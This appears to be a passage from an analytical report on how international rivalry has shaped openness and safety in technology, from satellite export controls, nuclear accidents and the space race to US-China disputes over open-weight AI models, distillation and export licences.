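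A smaller change later in 2000 is better evidence that foreign competition mattered. European governments agreed to remove most licensing requirements for encryption sent to one another and to a few close partners. The Clinton administration responded by letting American companies export to the European Union and eight other countries on similar terms, so that they would not be at a disadvantage. That October the US government chose a Belgian design as its new encryption standard, from 15 candidates submitted from several countries. The public competition gave it a better-tested code than it could have got by excluding foreigners.

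### When Congress made satellites munitions

China entered the commercial space business by launching other countries' satellites cheaply, and from 1988 the United States let American-built satellites fly on Chinese rockets. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an Intelsat satellite built by the American company Loral crashed just after take-off and killed people in a nearby village. Engineers from Loral and another American company, Hughes, helped review the accident, and the Chinese received some of their findings without US government approval.

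This alarmed members of Congress because satellite launchers and long-range missiles have much in common. A committee led by Representative Christopher Cox concluded that the companies' advice could help China make its missiles more reliable. In 1998 Congress passed a law that, from March 1999, moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's export list to the State Department's munitions list. Loral later paid $20 million to settle the government's case against it. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, paid $32 million.

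The law covered sales to every country, including America's allies. A satellite company needed State Department approval even to discuss technical details with a European customer or insurer. When the US Air Force and the Commerce Department surveyed the industry in 2007, companies estimated that the rules had cost them roughly $600 million a year in foreign sales. The companies had a reason to estimate high, and demand for satellites had also slumped after the dot-com boom. But some customers clearly did switch suppliers. The European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space advertised satellites with no parts covered by the munitions rules, and Chinese rockets launched several of them.

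American officials eventually accepted that the rules were too broad. In 2012 the Defence and State Departments reported that most communications satellites could leave the munitions list without harming national security. Congress restored the president's power to move them, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list in November 2014. The ban on exporting them to China or launching them there remained.

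### One rival at a time

| Case | Could customers go elsewhere? | Did restriction still help the leader? | Did the leader fear that a rival was learning? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS, 2000 | Hardly, but they could correct the signal | Very little | No | Opened |
| Imagery, 1994 | Yes | Only for the best technology | Only for the best technology | Opened up to rivals' level |
| Encryption, 2000 | Partly | Yes, but less than before | Not much | Opened |
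| Satellites, 1999 | Yes, to European makers | Congress thought so | Yes | Closed |

The rule fits GPS only if "customers can switch" includes getting around a restriction while still using the system. Differential GPS let users do this, and much of it was American. The rule needs a similar adjustment for the early history of encryption, because universities had the effect that the rule attributes to a competing country. In these cases the leader had lost control of the supply, and a second country is only one way that can happen.

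In the satellite case, the United States faced both pressures. Customers could buy from Europe, and Congress thought that China was learning. Fear of China prevailed for 15 years, until European competition led the United States to open the trade to everyone except China. A leader can therefore open up in response to one rival and close in response to another, as the United States did when it shared reactor science under Atoms for Peace but kept bomb designs secret. The number of competing countries is a poor guide to openness without knowing who they are and what they could learn.

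The rule comes from the same four cases it explains, so their fit doesn't independently confirm it, and all four concern decisions by one government. It also works best when a product can be separated from the knowledge needed to make it. People could use a more accurate GPS signal without learning how to build the satellites, and buy American photographs without being able to copy the camera. Open-weight AI models are harder to classify, because anyone who downloads one gets both the product and something to learn from.

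## Did rival states cut corners on safety, and did they help each other?

Rival states have hurried dangerous machines into use and hidden the accidents that followed. But the United States also handled plutonium carelessly when no other country had a bomb. And in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, a Pentagon official publicly described a way to stop a rogue officer from firing a nuclear weapon, hoping the Soviet Union would copy it.

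### Would the air catch fire?

In the summer of 1942, physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work on the theory of the atomic bomb. Edward Teller pointed out that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and that the heat from this fusion might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, went to see his superior, Arthur Compton, about the danger. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) quotes Compton's later recollection of the dilemma: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than risk ending humanity. In the terms of the race models, Compton thought a disaster would be far worse than losing, even to Nazi Germany.

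Hans Bethe, another of the physicists, worked through the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", as he recalls in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. According to Ord, it had looked possible only because Teller made very pessimistic assumptions.

The calculation compares how fast fusion releases energy with how fast the hot air radiates it away, because a reaction can spread only if the release is faster. Teller and two colleagues used the size and electrical repulsion of nitrogen nuclei to estimate how readily they fuse, and found that the air would always lose energy faster than fusion released it. But they wrote this up in 1946, the year after Trinity, the first bomb test. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, point out that when the test took place, nobody had yet measured how readily the nuclei fuse. Scientists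 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory did so in the early 1950s and found that fusion was even less likely than Teller's group had assumed. One of them, Alexander Zucker, said that for security reasons nobody told him directly why the data mattered.

A 1959 magazine feature, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, credited Compton with a rule that the risk of ignition must not exceed about three in a million. In a reply quoted in Discover's article of the same title, Bethe later rejected the idea that there had been any such probability and called ignition "simply impossible".

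Ord accepts the physics but criticises the procedure. Wartime secrecy ruled out any outside review, and the scientists wanted their country to have the bomb, which may have biased them. He suggests the project could have asked a second team to analyse the problem independently, or told a "red team" to make the strongest case for stopping. He cites the Castle Bravo test of 1954 as his reason for doubting even excellent physicists. Los Alamos predicted a 5-megaton explosion and got three times that, because scientists there had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing.

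The chance of such a mistake can matter more than the calculated risk. Suppose a calculation puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious error, in which case the true risk is one in a hundred. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated figure.

There is fairly good evidence that secrecy weakened the check. It is harder to show that the race weakened it, because the physicists took the worry seriously during the war, and waiting for measurements might have taken years. Ord notes that a German bomb could have caused the same catastrophe, so stopping the project would not have removed the danger.

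### Carrying on without Germany

Many scientists joined the American project to get a bomb before Germany did. Germany decided against a full-scale bomb programme in 1942, but the Allies did not know this, so they considered another weapon as well. According to Ord, by mid-1943 some leading American scientists feared that Germany might poison Allied food supplies with radioactive material from reactors. They began theoretical work on doing the same, but dropped it after further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to try.

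General Leslie Groves, the project's director, was convinced by the start of December 1944 that there was no German bomb. His biographer Stan Norris gives this date in a comment on Wellerstein's (2012) blog post *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, and adds that Groves tried to limit the spread of the news so that the scientists would keep working.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, heard this that month or shortly before, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to *Rotblat Account*, the reason colleagues most often gave him for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

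Rotblat's departure may be less simple than he made it sound. According to Wellerstein, Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues that the British pushed him out. The British were in a dispute with Groves over French scientists who wanted to go home to Paris, and removing everyone who wasn't British from their team would have made things easier. Rotblat also had a wife trapped in Poland. He said that Groves had shocked him in March 1944 by remarking that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, but Norris points out that Rotblat stayed for another eight months. The news about Germany seems to explain the timing of his departure better, whatever part the British played.

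The Manhattan Project did not slow down when Germany surrendered, which suggests that fear of Germany was not all that drove it. Few people at Los Alamos even questioned whether to continue, according to CERN Courier. The Army held the Trinity test ten weeks after the surrender, and timed it for the day before President Truman was due to begin talks with Stalin at Potsdam.

The Manhattan Project is only a partial test of whether caution returns when a rival disappears, because the United States was still fighting Japan and some of its leaders already saw the Soviet Union as the next rival. But it shows that a project can continue after the threat that justified it is gone. By late 1944 it had cost more than a billion dollars, and thousands of people had a stake in finishing it.

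### Two deaths at Los Alamos

The American monopoly offers a cleaner test. On 21 August 1945, six days after Japan announced its surrender, the physicist Harry Daghlian was stacking heavy metal bricks around a ball of plutonium at Los Alamos. The bricks brought the plutonium closer to a chain reaction by reflecting neutrons back into it. He was working alone at night, against the laboratory's rules, when he dropped a brick onto the ball. He died of radiation sickness 25 days later.

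Nine months after the accident, Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment with the same ball of plutonium. He lowered a metal half-shell over it, keeping the last gap open with a screwdriver instead of the spacers that would have held the shell at a safe distance. The screwdriver slipped, and Slotin died nine days later. Seven other people in the room received radiation doses.

No foreign competitor could have overtaken the United States in the time it would have taken to fit the spacers. Slotin was confident, he had done the experiment many times, wartime habits persisted, and the laboratory was busy preparing for bomb tests that summer. It had tightened its rules after Daghlian's death but still let people do such work by hand. After Slotin's death, it moved the experiments to remote control. The two accidents contradict the 2013 race model's implication that a team with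 no rivals takes every precaution, though they are too few to show how often a monopolist is careless.

### An anthrax leak and a false explanation

In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The KGB took away hospital records, but two pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid notes on 42 of the victims, along with their tissue samples.

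The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson led a team to the city after the Soviet Union collapsed. They plotted where the victims had been during the day and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory. Livestock had died further along the same line. The strip matched the wind direction on 2 April. The team published its findings in *Science* in 1994, two years after President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the military was responsible.

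By 1979 the Soviet biological weapons programme was competing with a rival that had already stopped, as the Manhattan Project was after 1942. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and both countries had joined the treaty banning such weapons, but Soviet officials apparently thought the Americans were still working on them in secret.

Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it. If so, the immediate cause was a lapse that could happen in any factory. Rivalry helps explain why the laboratory was handling so much anthrax, but there is little evidence that hurry caused this leak. Secrecy had a clearer effect. Because the treaty banned the work, the government could not admit what had happened without admitting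 that it was cheating. The treaty did not provide for routine inspections, so nobody could check the story about meat. Officials handed out antibiotics and vaccines in the city, so it is hard to say how many deaths the false explanation caused.

### Oxygen fires and a parachute

In March 1961, Valentin Bondarenko, a 24-year-old trainee cosmonaut, was near the end of a long isolation test in Moscow. The air in his chamber was rich in oxygen, which makes things burn much faster. He cleaned his skin with alcohol-soaked cotton and threw it away, and it landed on a hot plate and caught fire. The pressure difference kept rescuers from opening the door quickly, and he died within a day. Less than three weeks later, Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. The Soviet Union kept Bondarenko's death secret until 1986.

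On 27 January 1967, a fire killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee in their spacecraft on the launch pad during a rehearsal for the first crewed Apollo flight. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, about three times the pressure it would have used in orbit. The inner hatch opened inwards, so the pressure from the fire held it shut.

Some writers on the space race have argued that the three Americans might have lived if NASA had known about Bondarenko. His accident also involved an atmosphere in which fire spread quickly and a door that rescuers couldn't open in time, and his death might have alarmed engineers more than a warning in a report.

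However, NASA already had warnings from within the United States. In 1962, fires broke out in oxygen-filled test chambers in Texas and Philadelphia, and a 1964 report written for NASA discussed the danger. NASA had also flown 16 crews in pure oxygen without a fire, which probably reassured it more than it should have. It did not classify the January rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket contained no fuel. Four days after the Apollo fire, which had been widely reported, two airmen died in another fire in an oxygen-filled chamber in Texas. News of Bondarenko's death might have helped, but it seems unlikely to have prevented the Apollo fire.

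The Soviet Union launched Soyuz 1 that April, although all three uncrewed tests of the spacecraft had gone badly wrong. Its political leaders wanted a success in space for the revolution's fiftieth anniversary year. The main parachute failed to open and Vladimir Komarov died. The launch of a second spacecraft with three more cosmonauts had already been cancelled because of problems with Soyuz 1 in orbit. Engineers later found that the second spacecraft's parachute had the same fault.

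Of the cases here, Soyuz 1 is the clearest example of a race leading a state to accept a known danger. Soviet officials went ahead with the launch even though they had known about their rival's Apollo fire for twelve weeks.

Both countries then stopped flying crews for at least 18 months, and both started again in October 1968. Competition did not prevent this long pause after the deaths, though neither side had to wait while the other flew. Cooperation later made the Soviet Union more candid. Three cosmonauts died in 1971 when a valve let the air out of Soyuz 11, and Soviet engineers explained the failure to NASA while the two countries were preparing to dock their spacecraft in orbit. NASA had a direct interest in knowing what had gone wrong because American astronauts were going to enter a Soyuz.

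### Locks for a rival's bombs

A permissive action link is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that keeps the arming circuit disconnected until someone enters the right code. The earliest versions were little more than combination locks with a few digits. Later ones disable the weapon after several wrong guesses and are so deep inside it that a thief would have to take the warhead apart to bypass them. The code can also be split between two people.

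American officials wanted these locks because the United States had placed nuclear weapons with its allies in Europe. In 1960 members of Congress visiting NATO bases saw American bombs on allied aircraft with a single American sentry guarding them. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe.

An unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans as much as an unauthorised American one. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the American locks on nuclear weapons in a speech at the University of Michigan, and American scientists reportedly raised the idea with Soviet colleagues too. The United States shared the principle but not the designs. The Soviet Union later built its own locks, though it might have done so anyway because it already had strong reasons to control its officers.

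The United States has treated other countries differently.

- It secretly advised France on nuclear weapons from the 1970s, reportedly including on safety.
- It helped Russia store and transport warheads safely after the Soviet Union broke up.
- It refused when Chinese weapons scientists asked about permissive action links in the 1990s.
- After 2001 it gave Pakistan money for fences, detectors and training, but not the locks. Pakistani officials also worried that American equipment might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

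A country can choose not to use locks on its nuclear weapons even when another country is willing to supply them. Britain had close access to American weapons knowledge, but until the late 1990s the Royal Air Force armed some of its nuclear bombs with a key like one for a bicycle lock, according to a 2007 BBC investigation.

### When can rivals share safety technology?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, tries to explain this pattern in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). He argues that a shared interest in avoiding accidents is not enough for rivals to help each other, because it also matters how complicated the safety technology is. A state can share a simple device by describing the idea behind it. Once Soviet engineers knew that a coded switch could block the arming circuit, they could design one themselves, and the Americans had revealed almost nothing about their warheads.

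Engineers find it hard to write down the practical knowledge behind a complex device, so experts from the two countries have to work together closely. A modern lock is part of the warhead's design, so explaining how to fit one may reveal how the weapon works. The recipient may also have to reveal its own design to get useful advice. Ding argues that states will take this risk only if their technical experts already know and trust one another.

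American and Russian weapons scientists built up such ties in the 1990s, and their governments exchanged fairly sophisticated knowledge. American ties with China and Pakistan were weaker, and the governments cooperated less. This would explain why the United States could help the Soviet Union, its main enemy, in 1962 but refused to help a less hostile China thirty years later.

The theory fits the cases well, but there are only a few of them, and scientists usually find it easier to build trust when their governments get on. The United States also had an unusually urgent reason to help Russia, because it feared that poorly guarded weapons there might be stolen. In 1999, the Cox committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, which made further contact between the two countries' weapons laboratories politically very difficult, however well the scientists got on.

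Another objection, which applies to any help, is that a state that trusts the locks on its weapons may feel able to spread them around or keep more of them ready to fire. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe describe this risk compensation in their race model, and it might cancel part of the benefit of the help.

China and the United States cooperated more in civilian nuclear work. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), a first-hand account by a former director of Los Alamos, describes China as a latecomer to nuclear science, power and safety that was eager to learn from the United States. The United States had little to fear from China's progress in that relationship. The two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. Their rivalry has since derailed official cooperation there, according to NTI (2026), an American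 non-profit that works on nuclear risks. Experts from both countries still met at the centre unofficially in July 2026.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the precedent of the locks to AI. It warns that technical help might make Chinese AI more capable as well as safer, and suggests that talks about risk management or incident reporting may be a better option. In Ding's terms, such talks are closer to the simple coded switch, since a country can describe how it reports accidents without explaining how it trains its models.

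### One reputation for every reactor

The nuclear power industry found a way to share much more safety information. Before the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, Soviet reactor designers knew from 1983 tests at another plant that inserting the control rods into this type of reactor could briefly increase its power instead of reducing it. The designers did not properly warn the operators at Chernobyl, whose reactor exploded seconds after they tried to shut it down. This secrecy kept safety information from people in the same country, and foreign competitors would have gained little from it.

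The 1986 Chernobyl accident hurt the nuclear industry far beyond the Soviet Union. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the next year, and Italy closed its remaining plants. In May 1989, reactor operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). They copied much of it from an American association set up after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

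The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) sends engineers from member companies to inspect one another's plants and keeps the inspection reports confidential. It also circulates reports of faults and near misses so that other operators can look for the same problem. An operator can therefore admit a mistake to people who can learn from it without alarming the public or giving its government a reason to punish it.

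Around 30 countries run reactors, but most operators sell electricity at home, so they have less reason to cut corners on safety than simple race models would predict. A French company loses nothing if a Japanese one runs its plant better, and it may lose a great deal if the Japanese plant has an accident. AI developers compete for the same customers, so they would find this part of the arrangement harder to copy.

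Shared reputation has not prevented every disaster. Tokyo Electric Power, which ran the Fukushima plant, was a WANO member. In 2008 its own engineers estimated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres, far above the plant's defences, could strike. The company had not acted on the estimate when a wave of about that size hit in 2011. WANO's inspections had focused on how well staff ran their plants, and it had no power to order a higher sea wall. After the disaster, members agreed to more frequent inspections that also covered plant design and emergency preparations.

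### Comparing the cases

| Case | Number of states | Secrecy | Safety outcome | Strength of the causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition, 1942–45 | The United States and its allies, against a feared German project | Very high | Checked in theory but not by measurement | Good that secrecy limited review, weak that the race did |
| Plutonium accidents, 1945–46 | One | High | Two deaths | Good that a monopoly doesn't guarantee care |
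| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | One, which believed it had a rival | Very high | At least 66 deaths | Good that secrecy hid the cause, weak that rivalry caused the leak |
| Spaceflight, 1961–67 | Two | High in the Soviet Union, lower in the United States | Five deaths in the accidents described | Fairly good for haste in Soyuz 1, weak for the effect of hiding Bondarenko's death |
| Permissive action links, 1962 | Four with the bomb | Principle public, designs secret | Soviet Union later built its own locks | Weak, since it might have done so anyway |
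| WANO, from 1989 | About 30 with power reactors | Reports shared among members | Regular inspections by other operators | Good that shared reputation led to cooperation, weak on how many accidents it prevented |

The number of states does not predict the outcome in these cases. The most cooperative arrangement has the most participants, and two of the worst lapses happened where no rival was active. Secrecy better explains why people failed to learn from mistakes, both across borders and within countries.

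Even that comparison favours secretive states, because it can include only accidents historians know about. Bondarenko's death stayed hidden for 25 years, and the evidence from Sverdlovsk survived largely because two doctors disobeyed the KGB. American accidents usually became public much sooner.

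## What has rivalry between the United States and China done to openness in AI?

Since the start of 2025, anyone with enough hardware has been able to download strong AI models, while Chinese firms have found it harder to use American models and chips. Chinese developers released the weights of some of their best systems for free, and American firms and officials responded partly by backing American open models. But OpenAI and Anthropic hid what competitors might copy, and in October 2026 China proposed export licences for its most advanced models. The rivalry doesn't explain all of this, because firms in the same country have often made opposite choices.

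### Why Chinese developers give models away

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. It performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best model of that kind, and anyone could download it, change it and sell products built on it. Moonshot, Z.ai and others have since released the weights of their own leading models. By July 2026 Chinese labs supplied practically all of the world's up-to-date open language models, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*.

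The firms had commercial reasons to release their models openly. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that openness cost them revenue but won them trust, users abroad and brand recognition. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that keeping a model closed would protect a company only briefly, and that publishing helped attract talented staff. Openness also helps a firm that is short of chips, because customers who download a model run it on their own hardware.

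The Chinese government has supported open releases but has not promised to allow them indefinitely. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that openness was only the first of four views Xi set out. The second was that AI must stay secure and controllable.

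### How the United States responded

DeepSeek's R1 changed the debate over open models in the United States. Less than two weeks after its release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he thought the company had been on the wrong side of history over open models, but that changing course was not its top priority. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019.

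Two weeks earlier, the White House had argued in its AI Action Plan that open models had geostrategic value because they could become global standards in business and research. The plan offered developers support but left them to decide whether to release their weights. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) cites it as an example of governments treating openness as a strategic priority. OpenAI had already announced in March that it would release an open model, so the plan can't have prompted gpt-oss, though DeepSeek's success may have.

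Meta had given away its Llama models for years, but it kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026. That August it released the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, urged the US government to lower barriers to open models, Hindustan Times reported.

Some Americans want less openness when the models are Chinese. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, Feng (2026) reported that people in Silicon Valley debated whether the United States should ban Chinese open models after Moonshot released Kimi K3. The models' growing use overseas had worried people in Washington. American officials had wanted open models to spread a country's technology abroad, and Chinese open models were spreading China's.

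### Has China begun to restrict releases?

The first sign of a change came in July 2026, when The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss export limits and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. Concern about powerful American models such as Anthropic's Mythos had added to the pressure for restrictions. The talks covered both closed and open models, according to Transpacifica, but any limits might apply only to future models. The unnamed sources didn't know whether the limits would take effect.

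On 16 October the Chinese commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of restricted exports. Exporters could not sell some of them abroad at all and would need a licence for the rest. The licensed group includes the weights, source code and training methods of any large model that meets at least one of three conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train it. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI's estimates, found that no released Chinese model had reached this level and that the largest had used about a fifth as much.
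- It has at least two trillion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. Four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or some other measure.

The last condition could cover much smaller models. Colville notes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which is below the size limit, was the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

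The draft makes exceptions for open releases. In a statement reprinted by the financial news site 金融界 (*商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, 2026), the commerce ministry said the controls would not cover technology already public through open release or academic papers. Firms that wanted to open-source a restricted technology would get a licence automatically, almost as soon as they reported it. Firms would not need a licence to let foreigners use a model through an app or over the internet.

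Nobody knows how automatic the licences would be. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found no established procedure for technology exports, but says that automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. He thinks the ministries mainly want to monitor releases, though they could later use the system to delay or block them. Slow licences would give firms a small reason to keep their models closed, since selling access would need no licence. In the short run, the draft may instead encourage firms to release models openly before the rules take effect.

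The ministry said it wanted to keep dangerous technology, such as AI that writes malicious code, away from criminals and other hostile groups. That explains the bans on exporting hacking tools better than the controls on general models, which ChinaTalk thinks mainly protect intellectual property. China has also used the list in a dispute with the United States before. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) notes that China added algorithms to it in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business.

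*China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, still described the controls as a proposal on 3 December. But one requirement, that firms register exports of the listed technologies in advance, has been in force since 16 October. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) gives licensing model weights to foreign users as an example of such an export, and warns companies not to rely yet on the promised exceptions. It is less clear whether a firm must register before posting weights online for everyone. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says the range of activities requiring registration remains unsettled.

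So far there is no sign that the authorities have blocked an open release. Four days after the draft appeared, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, software for running models more efficiently. Colville thinks the final rules could require a licence for similar software.

The United States briefly had a similar rule. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The controls exempted published weights, so firms could still release weights openly, as in China. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May.

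### Papers and passports

Some American labs have become more reluctant to publish research, but rivalry with China may explain little of this. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for generative AI papers it considered strategic. Current and former staff said it had become harder to publish anything that competitors could use or that made Google's Gemini models look worse than others. The competitors they had in mind included OpenAI, which is also American.

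DeepSeek, by contrast, published a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature* in September 2025 that explained how it had trained R1. But limits on Chinese researchers' travel have tightened, with direct state involvement. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States. The authorities feared that the travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the Americans might detain them and use them as bargaining chips. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely because the company's owner was holding their passports.

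Travel limits can restrict the spread of knowledge even when labs keep publishing because, as Ding found with nuclear safety technology, experts can't easily write down everything they know. Chinese officials also seem to think that people and companies spread knowledge. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal. Firms must now register before a foreign buyer takes control of any of the listed technologies.

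### Copying, chips and restricted models

The fiercest dispute is over distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges with its Claude models, and blamed Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). OpenAI similarly accused people associated with Moonshot. The National Security Agency and two other US agencies then accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation and advised American firms how to prevent it, as China's Ministry of Commerce noted in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026).

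Chinese officials and firms reject the charge. When US officials threatened sanctions that July, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) accused them of using groundless pretexts to stigmatise Chinese companies. Moonshot attributed Kimi K3's improvement to changes in its architecture.

The number of exchanges is weak evidence of how much the Chinese firms gained, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in making the accusation. Reports from after American firms improved their defences are more informative. In November people familiar with Z.ai's plans told Reuters that its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was behind schedule, and one of them partly blamed the defences. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains that distillation mostly helps with post-training, the refinement that follows a model's main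 training. Preventing it would therefore slow updates to existing models first.

New chip rules could delay flagship models more. Since 19 November the United States has required licences for certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Some operators that already do this have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Moonshot, which rents most of its computing power abroad, expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all of that supply. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that the effect will vary by firm. Alibaba also relies heavily on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use Chinese chips.

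These rules don't restrict what anyone may publish. But Moonshot and Z.ai supply many of the best open models, so slowing them down would leave the rest of the world with fewer to download.

American firms have also restricted who can use their models. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that were more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they were based. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could fix flaws in their software before hackers got similar tools. OpenAI let only a small group of testers use the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra. Both firms would have had reason to limit hacking tools even without rivalry with China, since criminals anywhere could misuse them.

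Restrictions by nationality are harder to explain that way. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, says the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. As reported, the request would have shut out people from allied countries as well as China. The restrictions were later lifted.

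### What outsiders can see and test

Chinese and American developers tend to disclose different things. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai usually publish the size of their models and describe how they work, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep these details secret for their flagship models. The leading American firms publish more about dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reviewed seven developers and found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial testing for dangers such as help with biological or cyber attacks. The other four were the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Z.ai and the American firms Meta and xAI.

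Disclosure seems to have declined overall. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on what they reveal, the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index also changed its criteria and its list of companies, which may explain some of the fall. American firms had both the highest score (IBM, 95) and one of the lowest (xAI, 14), so competition from China can't have determined how much they disclosed.

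Chinese models have become easier for outsiders to inspect, because anyone, even a rival government, can download an open model and test it without permission. British and American officials did this with Kimi K3. Chinese testers don't have this kind of access to the leading American models.

The dispute over copying has made American models harder to examine. When Anthropic hides its models' full reasoning from competitors, independent researchers who want to know how a model reached an answer can't see it either, which can weaken safety checks.

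### Does openness make the race more dangerous?

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how openness could intensify a race. He used "openness" mainly to mean publishing code, algorithms and scientific findings. If every developer has the same methods, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the frontier.

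The leader can then take fewer precautions without losing its lead. Suppose it needs six months to design and test a way of controlling an otherwise finished system. With a one-year lead, it would still be ahead after the delay, but with a three-month lead it would fall behind. A precaution that makes the system slower or weaker could also put it behind. Bostrom adds that a larger group of competitors is more likely to include a reckless one and less likely to agree on restraint.

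He also expected openness to speed up AI research more than safety research, because safety researchers would probably share their work anyway. But he favoured some kinds of openness, such as sharing safety techniques and letting outsiders supervise a project's plans.

Dario Amodei's case for pacing depends on the same idea. Qian quotes him as saying that democracies should keep their lead as large as possible to have "breathing room". On this view, American secrecy can make Americans more careful if they use the extra time for safety.

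Supporters of openness reply that it makes coming second less of a disadvantage. If everyone will soon have much the same system, a developer gains less by being first. Bostrom accepts part of this, because a closer race makes it less likely that one developer will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. He quotes Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015 and argued then that giving AI to as many people as possible was the best defence against its misuse. Fear of concentrated power was common in that debate, and Krakovna (2016) called it justified in *Clopen AI*.

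In the 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues, when both teams' capabilities are known, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, or the fear of losing. If openness shrinks the lead, it therefore has to reduce enmity by at least the same proportion to keep safety from falling. For example, if openness cuts the lead by two-thirds, from 0.45 to 0.15, and enmity stays at 0.9, safety falls from 0.5 to 0.17. Enmity would have to fall to 0.3 to keep safety at 0.5.

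Open releases seem unlikely to ease the rivalry between the United States and China at the moment. Most open weights come from China, so Americans can use its best open models, but the Chinese can't download Claude or GPT-6. Governments also worry about the military and political power a winner might gain, and access to last year's model would do little to offset that power. Kimi K3's release evidently didn't reassure everyone, since it led some Americans to discuss bans. In Gan's more hopeful result, publication removes the contest for the commercial prize, but only if every lab publishes immediately.

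One-sided openness may even help the country that is ahead. Bostrom notes that computing power matters more when everyone has the same algorithms. The top American developers have far more computing power than DeepSeek, so if DeepSeek publishes a cheaper way to run models, they can use it on many more chips.

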